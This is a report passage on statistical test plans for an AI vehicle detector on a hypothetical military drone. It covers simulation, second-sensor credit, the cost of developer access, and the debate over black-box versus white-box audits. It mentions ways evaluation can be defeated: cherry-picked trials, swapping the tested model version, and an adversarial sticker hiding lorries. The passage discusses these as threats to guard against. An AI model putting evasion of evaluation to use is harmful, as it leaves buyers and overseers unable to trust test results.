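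The method used to calculate the confidence interval can add more tests than the simulator saves. Luo and colleagues offer a choice between the central limit theorem, which can be badly inaccurate when tests are few and misses are rare, and Chebyshev's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. At 95% confidence, Chebyshev's inequality needs about five times as many tests as the central limit theorem for the same margin. Badithela and colleagues use a method that gives a narrower interval than Chebyshev's inequality and is still valid for any number of tests.

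They also suggest a way to guard against a bad simulator. The tester calculates one interval from the paired data and another from the field tests alone, and gives three quarters of the permitted risk to the first and a quarter to the second. If the permitted risk is 5%, the field-only interval gets 1.25%. If the simulator were useless, a drone tester relying on that interval would need 86 field tests without a miss instead of 59.

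A tester can make a poor simulator more useful by fitting a model that predicts the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scene, such as the type of road, as Luo and colleagues did. The pairs of real and simulated results used to fit the model can't be used again in the estimate. Their condition for a net gain compares the correlations before and after fitting, but leaves out the loss of those pairs. If a tester used half of 200 pairs to raise the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6, the variance of the estimate would rise by about 70%, assuming unlimited simulations. The correlation would have to reach 0.79 for the variance to stay the same. Fitting the model to pairs from an earlier drone avoids this loss, provided that the relationship between simulated and real results also holds for the new drone.

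None of this shortens the 59-test plan, because the correlation can't be estimated without a miss in the field. Paired tests can support a zero-failure claim in another way, which becomes worthwhile when a developer updates the detector often. The tester flies 149 scenes in which the detector found the vehicle in simulation. If the detector finds the vehicle in all of them again, then, with 95% confidence, it misses at most 2% of such vehicles in the field. If it also misses at most 3% of all vehicles in simulation, its overall miss rate in the field is within the 5% limit.

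For one detector, the paired plan takes more field tests than the ordinary plan, 149 instead of 59. But for twelve monthly versions, the ordinary plan takes 708 field tests, while the paired plan could take 149 and a large number of simulations. This saving depends on misses that occur only in the field staying equally rare in every version. That might not hold if the developer trained later versions on images from the simulator, because those versions could improve in simulation but not in the field. The buyer would need to keep flying some scenes to check.

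### Accelerated driving simulation

Ordinary simulation finds rare accidents slowly. Accelerated simulation uses the importance sampling described earlier. It makes dangerous manoeuvres by other drivers, such as cutting in, far more common than in normal traffic, and gives each resulting crash a correspondingly smaller weight.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to choose such manoeuvres. Almost all driving is uneventful, so they kept only the critical moments in the training data. They reported that evaluation became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Their tests included a real car on a track, responding to virtual traffic.

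The weights are accurate only if the model of normal traffic is accurate. Huang and colleagues describe a lane change by three quantities: the other car's speed, its speed relative to the automated car, and the distance between them. Suppose 10% of drivers who cut in are going much too fast and 10% leave a very short gap. A model that treats the two as independent predicts that 1% of cut-ins have both features. If half of the fast drivers also leave a short gap, the true share is 5%. If nearly all crashes come from those cases, the simulation underestimates the crash rate by a factor of about five.

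Badithela and colleagues say that real-world tests remain the gold standard partly because the real environment is so difficult to model. Testers can record ordinary traffic without driving the automated car, and these recordings can show how often fast drivers leave short gaps, but not how other drivers will behave around the automated car.

Like other rare-event methods, acceleration would help the drone's tester only if the buyer wanted a far lower limit than 5%.

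### Credit for a second sensor

Architecture documents show what happens after the detector misses a vehicle. In Silverfish, the hypothetical weapons system that the project used, the drone is one of several sensors guarding an area. Freeman and Wach also list infrared cameras, video cameras, acoustic sensors and seismic sensors. The seismic sensors may still detect a vehicle that the drone misses.

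Suppose the buyer wants the whole system to miss at most 0.5% of vehicles. Showing this directly takes 598 tests without a miss. If the ground sensors catch 90% of the vehicles that the drone's detector misses, the detector may miss ten times as many, or 5%, which takes only 59 such tests to show. Software that monitors the detector and sends doubtful scenes to a person could relax the detector's requirement in the same way, as long as the person finds the vehicle in time.

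The ground sensors must catch 90% of the vehicles the detector misses. Sensors that catch 90% of all vehicles may catch only half of the small, quiet ones under trees, which the detector also tends to miss. If the detector misses 5% of vehicles and the sensors catch only half of those, the system misses 2.5%, five times the limit. Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming that two programs fail independently applies here too.

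To show with 95% confidence that the sensors catch at least 90% of the detector's misses, the tester needs 29 misses, all of them caught, or 46 if the plan allows one to go uncaught. The tester needs no correction for making two claims, because both requirements must be met. Misses are hard to collect, since a detector that passes 59 tests without a miss leaves none for testing the sensors.

| Source of the 29 misses | New field tests |
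|---|---|
| None needed: test the detector and sensors together | 598 |
| New flights, if the detector misses 4% | About 725 |
| New flights, if the detector misses 1% | About 2,900 |
| Misses already on record, with the sensor data | 59 |

This method reduces the number of new tests only if someone has already recorded the detector's misses. If earlier trials captured the sensors' data as well as the video, the tester can check the sensors on those misses without flying again. Collecting 29 misses on new flights takes about 580 tests at the highest miss rate the detector is allowed, 5%, which is roughly as many as testing the whole system directly. A better detector takes even more flights to produce 29 misses.

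The recorded misses must be a fair sample of those that would occur in use. Misses that a debug tester provoked in snow are weak evidence about misses in forests. The tester also can't count any misses that the developers used to tune the sensors. The buyer needs a limit on false alarms too, because sensors that sounded an alarm constantly would catch every miss.

Other design records can suggest what to test. In the project's football scenario, Seif and colleagues mapped where in the picture the detector made errors and found most of them near the edges. A company could share such a map without handing over its data. The drone's buyer might then overlap the flight paths so that every vehicle passes through the middle of the picture, and test the detector under that flight plan.

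A related method, systems theoretic process analysis, starts from the losses the buyer wants to prevent and works backwards through the design. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center describes a trial of the method on a drone whose operator can switch off the AI and take over. The analysis traced how jamming, deceived sensors and lost communications could each lead to a loss. For example, if the operator is also the backup when the AI misses a vehicle, losing communications removes that backup. The analysis gives the tester starting points for scenarios and places to put instruments, but it doesn't give probabilities.

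An update to the detector may also invalidate the credit for a second sensor. Retraining could remove the easy misses and leave those of small, quiet vehicles, which the ground sensors also have trouble detecting. The tester would then need 29 misses from the new detector, which would take longer to collect if it missed fewer vehicles.

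## Choosing between paying for access and running more tests

Several kinds of knowledge could shorten the drone's 59-test plan, but the buyer may have to pay for them. Access to a developer's material is worth buying if the tests it makes unnecessary would cost more than the access, the analysis and checking what the developer supplied.

Suppose the developer has records of the earlier trial in which the detector found all 30 vehicles. In the Bayesian plan, full credit for that trial cuts the new tests from 59 to 28. At $20,000 per field test, running 31 fewer tests saves $620,000, which is the most the buyer should spend in total on getting and using the records. The developer asks $250,000 for the records and the right to use them, and the buyer expects to spend $100,000 on analysis and $80,000 on checking.

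Counting the 30 earlier successes at full weight assumes that the trial resembled the drone's intended use. If the records don't show where and when the trial took place, nobody can check this, and a cautious buyer might count the successes at half weight, which would roughly halve the saving.

| | Full credit | Half credit |
|---|---|---|
| Field tests still needed | 28 | 43 |
| Field tests saved | 31 | 16 |
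| Value of the saved tests | $620,000 | $320,000 |
| Access, analysis and checking | $430,000 | $430,000 |
| Gain or loss | $190,000 gain | $110,000 loss |

The buyer may have to decide before knowing how much credit the records justify. With these figures, access pays for itself on average if the chance of full credit is above 37%. At a 50% chance, the buyer gains $40,000 on average by buying everything at once. If the developer lets the buyer spend the $80,000 on checking before paying for the rest, the average gain rises to $55,000, because the buyer can stop if the check fails.

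If a test costs only $2,000, the 31 saved tests are worth $62,000, which is less than the cost of the checking alone. Access could still pay for itself if the buyer used it for many purchases, such as a series of new versions, but the buyer would have to justify the credit again for each version.

The calculation so far leaves out the higher risk of accepting a bad detector after fewer tests. A detector with a 5% miss rate has a 24% chance of passing 28 tests and a 5% chance of passing 59. If there is a 10% chance that the old records are misleading and the miss rate is just over the limit, the shorter plan adds 1.9 percentage points to the chance of a mistaken purchase. If that mistake would cost $10 million, the added risk has an expected cost of about $190,000, which cancels the gain. A buyer who insists on 95% confidence, whatever the prior, still needs all 59 tests.

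### What the Pentagon's manual asks for

The Department of Defense's AI manual, DoD Manual 5000.101, makes the programme manager, who runs the purchase, responsible for giving testers certain material. It also tells test organisations to work with the manager on contract terms that would secure more material.

| Level of access | The programme manager must make available | Testers advise on contract terms for |
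|---|---|---|
| Model access | Trained models | Architectures and trained parameters |
| Training access | Training data and other relevant developer datasets, with metadata | Training and validation data, hyperparameters, the developer's computing environment |
| Design artefacts | Technical specifications of the model | Software emulations, interface documents, safety and assurance documents |

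Metadata describe the data, such as where and when an image was taken. Hyperparameters are the settings that control training. A software emulation imitates part of the system on another computer. The manager must also ensure that testers have the necessary data rights. The duties in the last column are weaker, because testers must advise on the contract but the programme does not have to buy everything they ask for.

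Under the manual, testers should have enough access to the datasets, models and training methods to evaluate the developer's own performance results. The manual doesn't present this access as a way to run fewer tests, but it allows data from the training phase to inform the scope of operational testing. It also directs testers to make full use of all relevant data, including data from the contractor's tests. Like its parent policy, the manual gives no rule for how much this evidence can reduce testing.

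### How far programmes obtain access

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, argued for broad rights four years before the manual appeared. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) say testers need rights to a system's decision-making software, its learning processes and the data it generates. Without knowing how a system makes decisions, testers can't tell how it will behave in situations they haven't tried. For example, if they learn that a self-driving car finds the edge of the road by its painted lines, they can predict without a test that it will fail on a dirt road.

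When the drone's operational profile is known, 59 random tests can put an upper limit on its miss rate without any knowledge of how its detector works. Porter and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that the only alternatives are to test exhaustively or to accept unknown risks. Their argument is stronger when a commander wants to use the drone outside that profile, where the 59 tests provide no guarantee.

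Porter and colleagues also report that programmes they dealt with refused to share information about how their systems made decisions. To protect their algorithms, the programmes also refused to let testers fit instruments to record the systems' behaviour. Porter and colleagues concede that granting rights to this access is against developers' interests and that the department has a history of failing to obtain such rights.

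More recent evidence from GAO suggests that testers still struggle to get access. GAO reviewed eight weapons programmes, and officials from nearly half of them said they had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy, the plan that shapes what the contract will buy. Air Force test officials said getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. The strategy for the T-7A, a training jet, did not describe timely access to the contractor's test data and digital model. GAO selected these programmes from weapons purchases in general, so its findings don't show how often AI programmes obtain what the manual asks for.

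A long negotiation can take more time than it saves. If the drone's team can fly three tests a week, 31 tests take about ten weeks, or a fifth of the extra year that some Air Force testers waited.

### Whether auditors need to see inside

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need the model's weights as well as information about how the developer built the system. With the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a harmful ability the developer tried to remove comes back. The training data and the developer's own evaluations help auditors decide what else to test.

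Access to internals can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might change its answers to suit a user's politics. Black-box auditors can only try many conversations and look for such changes, but auditors who can see the model's activations can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, although a better classifier might still find it.

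Most of these methods look for particular failures and do not measure how often failures occur. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The 59-test plan assumes random, independent tests and limits only the overall miss rate. Suppose a certain sticker hides any lorry from the detector, and one vehicle in 10,000 has one. The 59 tests have a 0.6% chance of including the sticker, but an attacker who discovered its effect could put it on every lorry. A buyer worried about this might pay for the weights even if having them didn't reduce the number of tests.

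Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Models with the same training data, learning procedure or architecture can behave differently, so none of these is enough to establish what a particular model will do. Queries to the trained model provide evidence about the system people will use, and auditors can apply the same black-box test to systems with different designs. Cen and Alur agree that some audits need more access, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how much more.

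Cen and Alur also describe an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the presumption determines who has the burden of proof. Under the drone's plan, the buyer presumes that the detector is unacceptable until it passes 59 tests without a miss. If the buyer instead presumed that the detector was acceptable and required 95% confidence to reject it, the detector could miss up to six of the 59 vehicles, or about 10%, and still pass. The choice of presumption can therefore matter more than access to the model.

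In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that audits cost more as access deepens. They estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels, where auditors query the model and rely heavily on the company's statements. The next level adds partial access to the model's internals and would cost $1 million or more, and the top two could cost several million dollars a year. These estimates, which Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain, are for companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. An audit of a vehicle detector should cost less, but even $300,000 would use up about half of the drone buyer's $620,000.

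Demand for auditors is growing. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Protecting both sides' secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy the model. Details of the architecture and training could help competitors, and the training data may contain personal information or expose the developer to copyright claims. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and internet policy, says that outside researchers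 risk legal action if they break a developer's terms of service. It also says that the access needed depends on the question, so a buyer who only wants a miss rate has a weak case for demanding full access.

Testers also have secrets to protect. If the drone's test images pass through the developer's computers, the developer could record them and use them for training. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements do too little to prevent this. They also warn that a developer could submit one version of a model for testing and sell another, and they suggest giving each version a unique identifier that reveals nothing about its design. The drone's buyer could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested software with one from the delivered aircraft.

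Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave those servers. Auditors could write their code using a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one. The developer would still have to restrict some outputs, because an auditor could use them to reconstruct the weights. Alternatively, auditors could work at the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, and sign confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing.

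*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, put the model and the questions in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents neither side could read. The enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only code both sides had approved. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. Brundage and colleagues note that such trials have so far used only small systems that are not in commercial service.

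A similar enclave could hold the drone's detector and the buyer's recorded scenes, and release only a pass or fail result. The developer would not learn which vehicles the detector missed, so the buyer could reuse the scenes within the limits described earlier. Live flights would still need other protection.

### Who vouches for the knowledge

Information from the developer is not independent evidence, because the developer gains if the buyer believes it. Even accurate records can mislead if they are incomplete. A detector with a 5% miss rate has a 21% chance of finding all 30 vehicles in a trial. If the developer ran five such trials and supplied only the best, there would be a 70% chance that the supplied trial showed no misses. The buyer should ask for the results of every trial and for logs that show how many took place.

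The buyer can check some of the material directly. A tester can run the supplied weights and compare their outputs with those of the delivered detector, or rewatch the 30 recordings to check the labels, which should cost far less than 30 flights. It is much harder to confirm that a list of training images is complete, or that the developer didn't use the trial footage to tune the detector. Such claims deserve little credit unless someone with no stake in the sale can support them.

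Brundage and colleagues recommend repeating a sample of the company's own evaluations, inspecting randomly chosen logs and protecting employees who report problems. They also say auditors should draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. The drone's buyer could likewise disregard the 30 successes if the developer withholds the trial logs.

They also say that an auditor's payment should never depend on the findings, and they want the industry to move away from audits that leave auditors financially dependent on the companies they examine. If the drone's developer pays a consultant to certify its records, the consultant may hope for more work and so be reluctant to criticise the records.

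### Keeping a reserve of random tests

An honest developer can also be wrong, so the tester should keep some tests that don't depend on any assumptions, drawn at random from the whole operational profile. The Bayesian plan already includes them, because the prior changes only the number of tests and the tester still draws them at random. If the true miss rate is about 10%, the plan's 28 tests have a 95% chance of producing at least one miss. A plan that uses knowledge of the model to decide where to test needs extra random tests.

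One of the earlier plans assumed that the detector misses at most 3% of vehicles in the 80% of scenes where it is confident. The tester then ran only 22 tests, all in the unsure scenes. Suppose the detector really misses a share *r* of vehicles in the confident scenes and none in the others. Its overall miss rate is 0.8*r*, so *m* random tests have a 1 − (1 − 0.8*r*)^*m* chance of including at least one miss. To make that chance at least 95%, the tester needs

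*m* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.8*r*).

| True miss rate in confident scenes | Overall miss rate | Random tests needed | Total with the 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 6 | 28 |
| 20% | 16% | 18 | 40 |
| 10% | 8% | 36 | 58 |
| 7% | 5.6% | 52 | 74 |

About a fifth of the random tests will fall in unsure scenes. The tester can count these towards the 22, so the totals could be slightly lower.

With 18 random tests, the plan would probably expose a 20% miss rate in the confident scenes and would still save 19 tests, worth $380,000. But if the true rate in those scenes is 7%, which exceeds the 5% limit, the detector has a 35% chance of passing all 18. Reducing that chance to 5% takes more tests in total than the original plan.

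The tester should choose the random tests without the developer's help and keep them secret. The Department of Defense's manual provides for a "trusted agent", appointed jointly by the programme manager and the test organisations, who could hold the tests.

The tester and the developer should also agree in advance what happens after a miss. A detector that misses 1% of vehicles everywhere has a 17% chance of missing at least one in 18 random tests, so a single miss doesn't prove the assumption wrong. They could withdraw the credit and start a fresh series of tests that the detector must pass without a miss. This gives a bad detector a second chance to pass, so the buyer should split the permitted 5% risk between the two attempts. With 2.5% for each, the number of tests in unsure scenes rises from 22 to 27, and the fresh series needs 72 tests.
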